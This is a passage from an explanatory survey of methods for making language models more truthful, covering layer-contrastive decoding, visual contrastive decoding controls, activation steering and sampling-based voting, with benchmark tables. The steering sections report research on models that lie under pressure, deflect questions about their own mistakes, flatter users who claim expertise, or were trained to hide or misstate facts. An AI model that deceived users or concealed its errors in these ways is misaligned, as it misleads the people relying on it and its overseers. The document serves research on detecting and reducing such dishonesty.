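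Dividing by an even distribution leaves the proportions unchanged. If an early layer gave Seattle and Olympia the same tiny probability, dividing by it would still leave Seattle ahead 5 to 4. DoLa should therefore do almost nothing on this model except truncate, and the multiple-choice results roughly match that. The table combines results from Chuang and colleagues for LLaMA-7B, Sakai and colleagues for the next two models, and Yu and colleagues for the rest.

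| Model | MC1, ordinary scoring | MC1, DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-7B, base | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base | 30.8 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, instruct | 47.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 |

The test has about 800 questions, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The base models all gained 4 to 7 points from DoLa, while the instruct models gained at most 2 and one lost 3. This suggests that later training already provides most of the improvement DoLa can offer, although the teams used different code and the two Mistral models are different versions. Mistral's instruct model without DoLa scored 12 points higher than its base model with DoLa, so on this test changing the weights raised the score far more than changing the decoder did.

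The open-ended results for Llama 3.1 8B changed more than an early layer with evenly spread probabilities can explain. True answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, while informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. The repetition penalty, a separate rule that usually accompanies DoLa and lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, may be one cause. The prompt contains the reply "I have no comment", so if the penalty covers the prompt, it makes that reply less likely regardless of what the layers contain. The penalty might also help explain the 2023 results for LLaMA-33B. Chuang and colleagues varied the penalty on two reasoning tests and found that it helped DoLa but hurt ordinary decoding.

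### Three successors

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, SLED (Self-Logits Evolution Decoding) compares the last layer's logits with those of earlier layers, treats the differences as hints of knowledge that the output underuses, and moves the last layer's logits a small step in the direction they suggest. How well this works depends on the step size. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes consulting SLED's developers and retuning the method on mathematics problems for newer models. In one of the paper's examples, greedy decoding and SLED both correctly state that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but then conclude that the comedian Josh Blue, who has a disability, could not take part.

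PruneCD replaces the early layer with a better amateur, which is the same model with a few layers skipped. Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time, measured the damage on a validation set from TruthfulQA, and skipped the layers whose removal did the most harm. The amateur still runs to the end of the stack, so it produces a peaked distribution, with an entropy of 2.27, and shares an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. Choosing the layers with labelled questions gives the method a little information about the truth from outside the model.

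| Test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 88.9% | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.0% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| School mathematics | 77.2% | 78.2% | 81.4% |

Much of the large increase in informative answers comes from how answers are scored. Yu and colleagues explain that PruneCD often writes "I have no comment" and then adds a short reason, such as a lack of recent data, and that the judges count this as both true and informative. The reason may well help a user, but it is not evidence that the model recalled more facts. On the two tests of plain factual recall, PruneCD beat greedy decoding by about half a point. The gain in mathematics is more convincing, because a reply there has to contain the right number.

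The most recent of the three is DESCAPE, which Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared with DoLa and SLED on three instruct models. These are the shares of true answers on TruthfulQA:

| Decoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 62.9% | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Beam search | 63.6% | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| DoLa | 57.2% | 65.9% | 58.4% |
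| SLED | 57.1% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| DESCAPE | 62.0% | 67.6% | 66.4% |

DoLa and SLED fell below standard decoding on all three models. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date knowledge, they cut Llama's strict accuracy from 30.0% to 16.8% and 15.7%, respectively. DESCAPE avoids such losses, but it builds on beam search, and its truthfulness scores differ by less than 2 points from beam search's. Its one large gain was on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in longer passages. Llama's score rose from 47.1 to 67.2, while the other two models gained less than a point over standard decoding.

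The reasoning behind DESCAPE undermines earlier methods more than its scores do. Ryu and colleagues measured how much a token's log-probability drops when they switch off part of a block of layers, which is a form of expert-minus-amateur score. The drop was larger for names, numbers and other factual tokens than for function words, as the theory of contrastive decoding predicts. But false tokens produced abnormally large drops more often than correct ones. In their example, the model favours "Finland" over the correct answer, "Estonia", and "Finland" has the abnormally large drop. A decoder that always picks the token with the largest contrast would therefore sometimes pick a false token because of its high score, so DESCAPE rewards moderate contrast and penalises extreme contrast.

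### Removing the contrast and keeping the gains

The sharpest tests of the explanation come from models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often report objects that aren't there, and contrastive decoding became a popular remedy. Here the expert and the amateur are the same model, but the amateur receives a spoiled input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least useful parts of the picture. The decoder then uses

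(1 + a) × normal logits − a × spoiled-input logits

where a sets the strength of the contrast. The theory is that a model without a clear view falls back on guesswork, which the subtraction then removes.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, checked this on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for exactly half the questions. They ran LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model, with greedy decoding on images from the COCO and GQA collections.

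| Question set | Decoder | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD made "yes" answers more common in both sets. This helped where the model had been answering "no" too often and hurt where it already answered "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues traced the shift to the distorted pictures, for which the model tends to answer "no". Subtracting those answers pushes the result towards "yes", whether or not the object is there.

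Two changes produced the same shift toward "yes" without using contrast or helping the model see the picture. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the COCO set to 87.6%. A rule that turned near-ties into "yes" raised it to 89.6%, which is better than VCD.

Their other control kept the plausibility constraint and dropped the contrast. Suppose the model gives "no" 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked whether a picture contains a mobile phone. Plain sampling returns "yes" about one time in eleven. If the cut-off is a tenth of the top probability, or 9.12%, the constraint removes "yes" and sampling becomes greedy. Across nine combinations of model and question set from GQA, the constraint alone produced between 52% and 93% of VCD's improvement over plain sampling. That is more than half in every case, but somewhat less than the "nearly all" Yin and colleagues report.

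In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues went further in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (multimodal language models, which handle pictures as well as text). They replaced VCD's contrast on each question with its average over all questions, a constant that carries no information about any particular picture. This raised accuracy on POPE from 85.0% to 86.5%. The same substitution raised SID's accuracy by half a point and lowered ICD's by a tenth of a point. A tuned constant reached 86.9%, but they tuned it on the test questions, so the untuned comparison is fairer.

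The contrast for an individual question adds so little because both sides of the subtraction contain much of the same information about whether the object is present, and that information largely cancels. A contrast that targeted errors should push harder against "yes" when the object is absent. For VCD, the size of the push separated false "yes" answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, and 96.5% of the false ones moved further towards "yes". A simple classifier on the activations could tell whether the object was present from layer 8 onwards, with an AUROC of 0.96, but Bendre and colleagues also found most of that information in the runs with spoiled inputs.

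They repeated the controls on free-form captions for 500 pictures. The figures below are the percentages of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture, so lower is better.

| Decoder | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
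| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On two of them, the constraint without the contrast easily beat both contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast on LLaVA with random numbers of similar average and spread, while keeping the constraint. With the random numbers, the error rate fell from 57.2 to 51.4 in the test matched to VCD, and from 51.8 to 51.5 in the one matched to SID. The second difference is too small to be meaningful with 500 pictures, but a contrast that finds errors should clearly beat random noise.

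These models are all fairly small, and the analysis of individual layers covers only LLaVA. Within those limits, the case against contrastive decoding for images is strong, because several different substitutes for the contrast worked as well or better.

### What carries over to text

The objection about greedy decoding does not apply to DoLa's main results. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for both DoLa and the baseline in the open-ended TruthfulQA comparison. The plausibility constraint never removes the top token, so it can't change a greedy answer by itself. The multiple-choice tests involve no sampling. The objection could apply to a smaller test in which GPT-4 compared chatbot replies. Chuang and colleagues sampled those replies at a temperature of 0.7, so the constraint alone could have improved DoLa's replies by making them less random.

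For other text methods, a lower temperature is a more plausible explanation of the gains. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a contrast to mathematical reasoning, but only at tokens where the model is unsure. The amateur is the same model reading a copy of its own reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. On competition problems, Tang and colleagues report gains of roughly 3 to 5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They use the same formula that is used for pictures. If the amateur gave every token the same logit, the formula would just multiply the normal logits by 1 + a, which is the same as dividing the temperature by 1 + a. They deliberately make the amateur's distribution flatter, so some of the gain could come from a lower temperature at uncertain tokens.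 Running greedy decoding, or lowering the temperature at those tokens without any contrast, would show how much.

Like the shift towards "yes", a change in how often a model says "I have no comment" can greatly affect its score on open-ended TruthfulQA, as LLaMA-33B's results show. This can't explain DoLa's gain on LLaMA-7B, which declined only 2.9% of questions without DoLa. A broader change of style might, because a decoder that favours openings such as "There is no" would score better without drawing on more knowledge. Style could explain one change in LLaMA-33B's answers. Under greedy decoding, it recommended séances, Ouija boards and mediums for contacting the dead, but with DoLa it answered that there is no known scientific way to do it. Some other corrections are harder to attribute to style. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model changed its answer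 from 4 July 1776 to the correct date, 2 August.

A constant bonus for sceptical openings would test the first possibility in the same way as the constant shift on POPE. The noise control could be copied just as easily, by keeping DoLa's constraint and repetition penalty but replacing the layer contrast with random numbers of the same size. In the closest experiment to this, Chuang and colleagues chose the contrasting layer at random. LLaMA-13B did worse as a result, which is evidence that DoLa's contrast is better than an arbitrary disturbance. It isn't conclusive, because a randomly chosen layer may disturb the logits by a different amount from the layer DoLa would have picked.

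## Can steering a model's activations make it honest?

Steering can make a model's answers more truthful, and in some recent experiments it also made models less likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The effect often fails to carry over to other kinds of falsehood, and part of it comes from the model becoming more cautious. Most steering methods also need examples labelled true or false, or honest or dishonest, which an ordinary decoder never receives.

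### How inference-time intervention works

Many later methods build on inference-time intervention (ITI). Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it on LLaMA-7B and two chat models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. It changes the output of attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the running vector for the current one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them. The method takes five steps:

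1. Split TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false. Run the model on every pair and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head. The probe takes a weighted sum of the head's numbers and converts it into a probability that the answer is true.
3. Rank the heads by how well their probes do on pairs held back from training, and keep the best K. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were no better than a coin toss.
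4. For each of these heads, find the direction that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
5. While the model writes, push each chosen head's output in that direction at every token.

With the push included, a layer turns its incoming vector x_l into

x_(l+1) = x_l + sum_h Q_l^h (a_l^h + α σ_l^h θ_l^h)

where a_l^h is the normal output of head h, θ_l^h is its truthful direction, and σ_l^h is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. Q_l^h converts the result back to the size of x_l. For heads outside the best K, θ is zero. (The formula leaves out the layer's other calculations.) Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15. Fifteen standard deviations is a very large push, but fewer than 5% of the heads receive it.

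### More truth and fewer answers

Li and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so none of the gains below come from a change in sampling. They found LLaMA-7B's steering direction using 5% of the questions. For the other two models, they found the direction using each half of the questions in turn and tested it on the other half.

| Model | True | Informative | True among informative answers |
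|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 97% | 29% |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1% | 89% | 43% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99% | 32% |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 98% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 93% | 52% |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 84% | 86% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published combined score, which is the true share multiplied by the informative share. The final column assumes that every uninformative answer counted as true. Even under that assumption, truthfulness rises substantially among informative answers, so refusals explain only part of the gain.

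As the steering strength α increases, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rises to a peak and then falls. The labels probably contribute to the refusals, because "I have no comment" is the reference answer for some TruthfulQA questions, so the average of the true answers leans towards declining.

Putting some of the labelled questions in LLaMA-7B's prompt as worked examples gave a combined score of 49.5%, higher than ITI (43.5%) or fine-tuning (36.1%). Using both the examples and ITI gave 51.4%. In the multiple-choice version, ITI barely changed how often the model ranked a true answer first, from 25.7% to 25.9%. With more labelled questions, that figure reached 28.8%.

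### A setting or an edited model

ITI adds the same vector at every step, whatever the question. Li and colleagues point out that an operator can therefore store it in the model by editing a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output:

bias_l = α sum_h Q_l^h (σ_l^h θ_l^h)

They released a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with this edit stored in the weights. A service could instead run the original model and apply the vector at run time, with an adjustable α. The two match exactly only if the service also steers while the model processes the question, because a stored bias acts on every token.

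Unlike a built-in temperature, the stored vector carries a small amount of outside information about truth. In LLaMA-7B each head outputs 128 numbers, so the whole intervention consists of about 6,100 numbers, which are the same for every question. They record which activations tend to accompany answers that people labelled true. They can't contain the answers themselves, such as the capital of Australia, which have to come from the model's weights.

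### Backing up before steering

Steering at a constant strength also affects answers that were already right. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers only when the answer seems to be going wrong. After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability p that the text has departed from the truth. If p exceeds a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, the decoder deletes the last ten tokens and rewrites them with steering of strength p × α. For example, if α is 60 and p is 0.55, the strength is 33.

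| Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA | True | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| Backtracking, trained probes | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Backtracking, class averages | 88.4% | 95.0% | 83.9% |

The last version skips probe training and compares each head's output with that head's average outputs for true and false answers. Its answers are somewhat less truthful, but nearly all are informative. With trained probes, increasing the steering strength or the number of heads still makes answers more truthful but less informative.

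Deleting tokens was essential. Without it, steering gave a combined score of 62.1%, worse than no steering. By the time a probe detects a false answer, the text already generated has usually committed the model to it, and steering at that point disturbs the text without removing the error. Adjusting the steering strength to p mattered less. A fixed strength scored 82.1%, slightly better than the adjusted one, although it did worse on multiple choice.

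Backtracking belongs more clearly to decoding than ITI does, even though both use the same kind of vector. A bias term can't store backtracking, because the steering depends on what the model has written so far and the method also deletes tokens, which is part of decoding.

### Correcting the answer instead of the activations

CORAL goes further in this direction. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, call it steering, but it reads the activations without changing them and then corrects the model's probabilities for a list of multiple-choice options. For each option j with probability p_j, they define the residual

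r_j = 1 − p_j if the option is correct, and −p_j if it is wrong

and train a small network to predict this number from the activations. CORAL shifts the predictions so that they sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, replaces any negative result with zero, and rescales. A factor γ sets the strength, and γ = 1 worked best.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to Sydney, 0.3 to Canberra and 0.2 to Melbourne as the capital of Australia, and the network predicts residuals of −0.3, 0.3 and 0. The corrected probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so Canberra now ranks first, a change that temperature scaling could not have made.

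The table shows the results for Mistral-7B Instruct. Miao and colleagues trained the network on questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, and used none from the last four tests. They trained a separate network for MMLU.

| Test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, ITI | Accuracy, CORAL | ECE, unsteered | ECE, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 0.185 | 0.033 |
| RACE | 61.4% | 61.5% | 74.9% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
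| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% | 66.7% | 74.4% | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% | 61.9% | 73.5% | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% | 74.4% | 82.4% | 0.329 | 0.031 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.2% | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| Math-MC | 44.9% | 27.6% | 45.7% | 0.202 | 0.032 |

Calibration improved on every test, sometimes by a lot. Accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points on three tests and by 3 or less on the others. The improvement on unfamiliar tests is good evidence that activations carry a fairly general signal of correctness. That signal seems too spread out to find in single features. When Miao and colleagues split another model's activations into thousands of simpler features and switched off 300 of them one at a time, calibration error changed by about a hundredth of a percentage point on average.

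CORAL brings in much more from outside the model than ITI does. Its network has nearly five million weights, trained on at least 8,000 questions with known answers, so using it is more like attaching a small grader to the model than changing a setting. It also needs a list of options to grade, which an ordinary conversation doesn't provide.

### From correct answers to honest ones

ITI, backtracking and CORAL are all designed to make a model's answers correct. To steer for honesty instead, researchers usually build a steering direction from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour and test it on MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure.

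In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) derived a steering direction from pairs of prompts that told the model to act honestly or dishonestly. They compared steering at one layer with steering spread over many layers, strongest in the middle and weaker towards both ends.

| MASK honesty | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
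| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Steering across many layers raised every model's score, but no model reached 50 with either method. Single-layer steering made two Qwen models less honest. The averages also include the quarter of the test that Góral and colleagues used to tune the steering, which probably makes the steered models' scores slightly too high.

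Steering did better than light fine-tuning towards the same target, which reached 28.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 29.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of steering also depends on which layers it is applied to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.6 when the same total strength was assigned to layers at random. It scored 11.9, well below its score without steering, when all of that strength was applied in a band around the best single layer.

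Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model replied under two system prompts, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. They trained a classifier on the activations from both sets of replies to get a steering direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest tokens. Their two main methods steer only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side, either by moving those activations to a fixed point on the honest side or by reflecting them across the boundary.

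On Llama 3.3 70B, the MASK score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed point and to 75.5% with reflection. The same direction also raised the score of a copy that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made less honest, from 46.2% to 79.4% with the fixed point and to 74.6% with reflection. The direction came from the original weights, so the fine-tuning had not removed it. Herbster and colleagues also saw MASK gains on Qwen3.6-27B.

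It is less certain how much of this is honesty. They describe the rise to 81.2% as a 60% cut in dishonesty, which implies that any reply that isn't a lie counts as honest, so an evasive reply raises the score as much as a truthful one. They also tested steering in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% and 80%. But impostors also lose if they play badly, and the fixed-point method, which produced the 95%, reduced Llama's general abilities. It steered many ordinary tokens that had nothing dishonest about them, because they fell near or below its boundary.

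Other researchers have found steering less useful. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate certain facts. Steering was a less reliable remedy than putting worked examples in the prompt, sampling without the chat format or fine-tuning on general honesty data. Herbster and colleagues attribute earlier weak results largely to poor training examples and a poor choice of layer. That is plausible, given how much the choice of layer affected Góral and colleagues' results. If so, a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence about whether the model could have answered honestly.

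### Directions that don't carry over

Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty direction in four settings but left flattery, which may be the hardest case, for future work. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they were almost useless at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

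Part of this gap comes from training. In the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth detected flattery with an AUROC of 0.74, but in the chat versions this fell to 0.59 and 0.62. A direction built from ordinary true and false statements may therefore fail to detect when a chat model names Sydney because the user hopes to hear it.

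A probe trained on all the datasets together detected every kind of lie, so a general direction exists, but it was not useful for steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to a bias term in the 8B model and measured the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Even the helpful directions mostly increased the model's confidence where it was already right, and did almost nothing where it had favoured the wrong answer. A direction can evidently separate true statements from false ones without being what the model uses to choose its answer.

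ITI's results outside TruthfulQA are mixed. Li and colleagues found that it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, and on two sets of factual questions by 1.5 and 4.7 points. In Miao and colleagues' tests, it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2 to 3 points on all three models. Even on TruthfulQA, it can do little for newer models. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that it raised a Qwen model's combined score only from 67.5% to 67.8%. Newer techniques can do better. The main method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised Llama 3 8B's score by about 17% while keeping over 96% of answers informative.

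### Truth, labels or caution?

A direction learned from labelled answers might represent truth, a cautious style, or something else the labels reward. Cheng and colleagues also applied their method to StoryCloze, where the model picks the more sensible ending to a short story. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.5%, apparently with directions fitted to that test's own labels. Neither ending is a fact about the world, so the method seems to push the model towards whatever the examples mark as correct.

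*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) gives a related reason for doubt. Steering along a truth direction made most models reverse their verdicts on almost every statement, both from true to false and from false to true. Steering can therefore make a model call false statements true, which changes its verdict without making it more accurate.

Several controls could separate these explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Has anyone run it? |
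|---|---|---|
| A random direction | Any disturbance helps | Yes, for ITI |
| False labels in place of true ones | The truth of the labels doesn't matter | For fine-tuning, but apparently not for steering |
| Unrelated chat examples | The honest content doesn't matter | For prompting and fine-tuning |
| A direction towards declining to answer | The gain is caution | Apparently not |
| True answers that sound like myths | The gain is a sceptical style | Apparently not |
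| Questions on which the model's belief is wrong | The gain is truth, not honesty | Apparently not |

At its best strength, the random direction raised LLaMA-7B's combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, compared with 42.3% for the truthful direction. This rules out the possibility that any large change to the activations would produce the same gain. But a random direction doesn't encode caution or a sceptical style either, so the comparison can't show whether the truthful direction's gain comes from those or from truthfulness.

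False labels would be a more revealing control for steering, judging by results from fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on examples with true labels and, separately, on examples with false ones. Both kinds of training changed its behaviour on an unrelated honesty test by the same amount. Casademunt and colleagues similarly found that ordinary chat examples, unrelated to honesty, made their models' answers more truthful, possibly by weakening the training that suppressed the facts. Without a control such as false labels, researchers could mistake the same kind of disruption from steering for honesty.

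The last control in the table is the only one that separates honesty from truth. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a prompt pressures it to say Canberra. Steering towards honesty should make it say Sydney, whereas steering towards truth should make it say Canberra. Researchers could check this by splitting their existing MASK results by whether the model's belief was correct. They would need to establish the belief without steering, because steering strong enough to change the model's answer under pressure might also change its answer to a neutral prompt.

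Using models that researchers have trained to lie is a poor substitute for this check. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that such models often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If training changed a model's belief as well as its statement, steering it back to the right answer makes it more truthful, but it wasn't being dishonest before.

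## Can many samples recover a truth that one answer misses?

Voting among many samples will usually recover a truth that a single sample misses if that truth is the model's most common answer. If a falsehood is more common, voting makes the falsehood more likely to be chosen, and recovering the truth requires a scorer that can recognise it. Unlike steering, voting and scoring don't change the model's activations, so they can only select from answers already in its output distribution.

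### Voting and scoring

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the voting method, called self-consistency. The model reasons through a question several times with random sampling, and the method selects the most frequent final answer. Different lines of reasoning can reach the same answer, and each counts as a vote for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics for PaLM-540B, an older Google model, with 40 samples.

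Best-of-n selection also draws several answers, but it scores each one and returns the highest-scoring answer. The score might come from the model's own probabilities, a second model trained to grade answers, or a program that checks them.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.3, with many other cities sharing the remaining 0.1. A coin toss settles tied votes.

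| Samples | Canberra wins the vote | Canberra appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 97% |
| 40 | 2% | over 99.99% |

The last column is 1 − 0.7^n, where n is the number of samples. With ten samples, a scorer that recognises the right answer would return Canberra 97% of the time. A scorer that uses the model's probability for each answer would almost always return Sydney, as the vote tends to.

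The true answer can win a vote among many samples without a majority. If its probability is 0.3, it would still win against seven false answers with a probability of 0.1 each. But the *Guide* also states that accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples, which is wrong whenever one false answer is more probable than the true one.

Voting over many samples can recover a true answer that lowering the temperature can't. In the earlier example of a bad opening, greedy decoding always began with a false "Yes" because the true answer's probability was split among three other openings. A vote counts those three versions as one answer, so the truth wins as the number of samples grows. Voting therefore amplifies the answer that the weights make most probable overall, which may differ from the one that greedy decoding reaches.

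### When the vote goes wrong

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on a few questions.

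That pattern is not very surprising, because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. A model whose vote is right on about a third of questions will therefore score lower on most of the others than it would with a single answer. Some of that lost accuracy came from lucky guesses, since guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which votes to trust. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found a positive but weak link between agreement and correctness, with no correlation above 0.6 in twelve comparisons.

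Token probabilities did no better at choosing between answers to the same question. When one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still put odds of hundreds of millions to one on that sample's final letter. By that point the model has written out its reasoning, which almost entirely determines the letter.

Polling different models draws on different weights, but the models may share the same misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

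### Where the scorer's knowledge comes from

Using a second language model as the scorer has the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges make correlated errors, and that these errors are about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. If the judge also has Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will not pick out the samples that correctly answer Canberra.

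The model's activations may also contain a better judgement than its output. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, provided early evidence for this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They drew 30 answers to each question and used a probe, trained on activations from labelled answers, to choose among them. On trivia questions that Mistral usually got right, the probe added little. On questions where Mistral was usually wrong, split between two answers or gave many different ones, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases.

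Those groups favour the probe, however. One consisted of questions on which the model gave the same false answer at least half the time, so voting was bound to fail there. The probes also rarely did better than token probabilities on a new task unless the task needed similar skills, such as recalling other kinds of facts. This suggests that much of what a probe learns is specific to the examples people labelled for it.

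Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a measurable definition. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and compute

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on which scorer ranks the answers. An external scorer may use only the probabilities the model outputs, including the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. An internal scorer may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer ranks answers significantly better than every external one.

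Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used a linear probe as the internal scorer. The probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best external scorer. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

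One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, its "True" judgements did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. A vote among samples would return "BMW", and ten samples would include "Volvo" about 11% of the time.

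The gain in accuracy from all this was much smaller than the gap in knowledge:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Vote among 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest whole-answer probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Perfect scorer | 44.3% |

The probe closed only about a tenth of the gap between greedy decoding and a perfect scorer. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close for any scorer that relies on the model, because a right answer that appears once in 1,000 samples may be a lucky guess.

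### Truths that never appear

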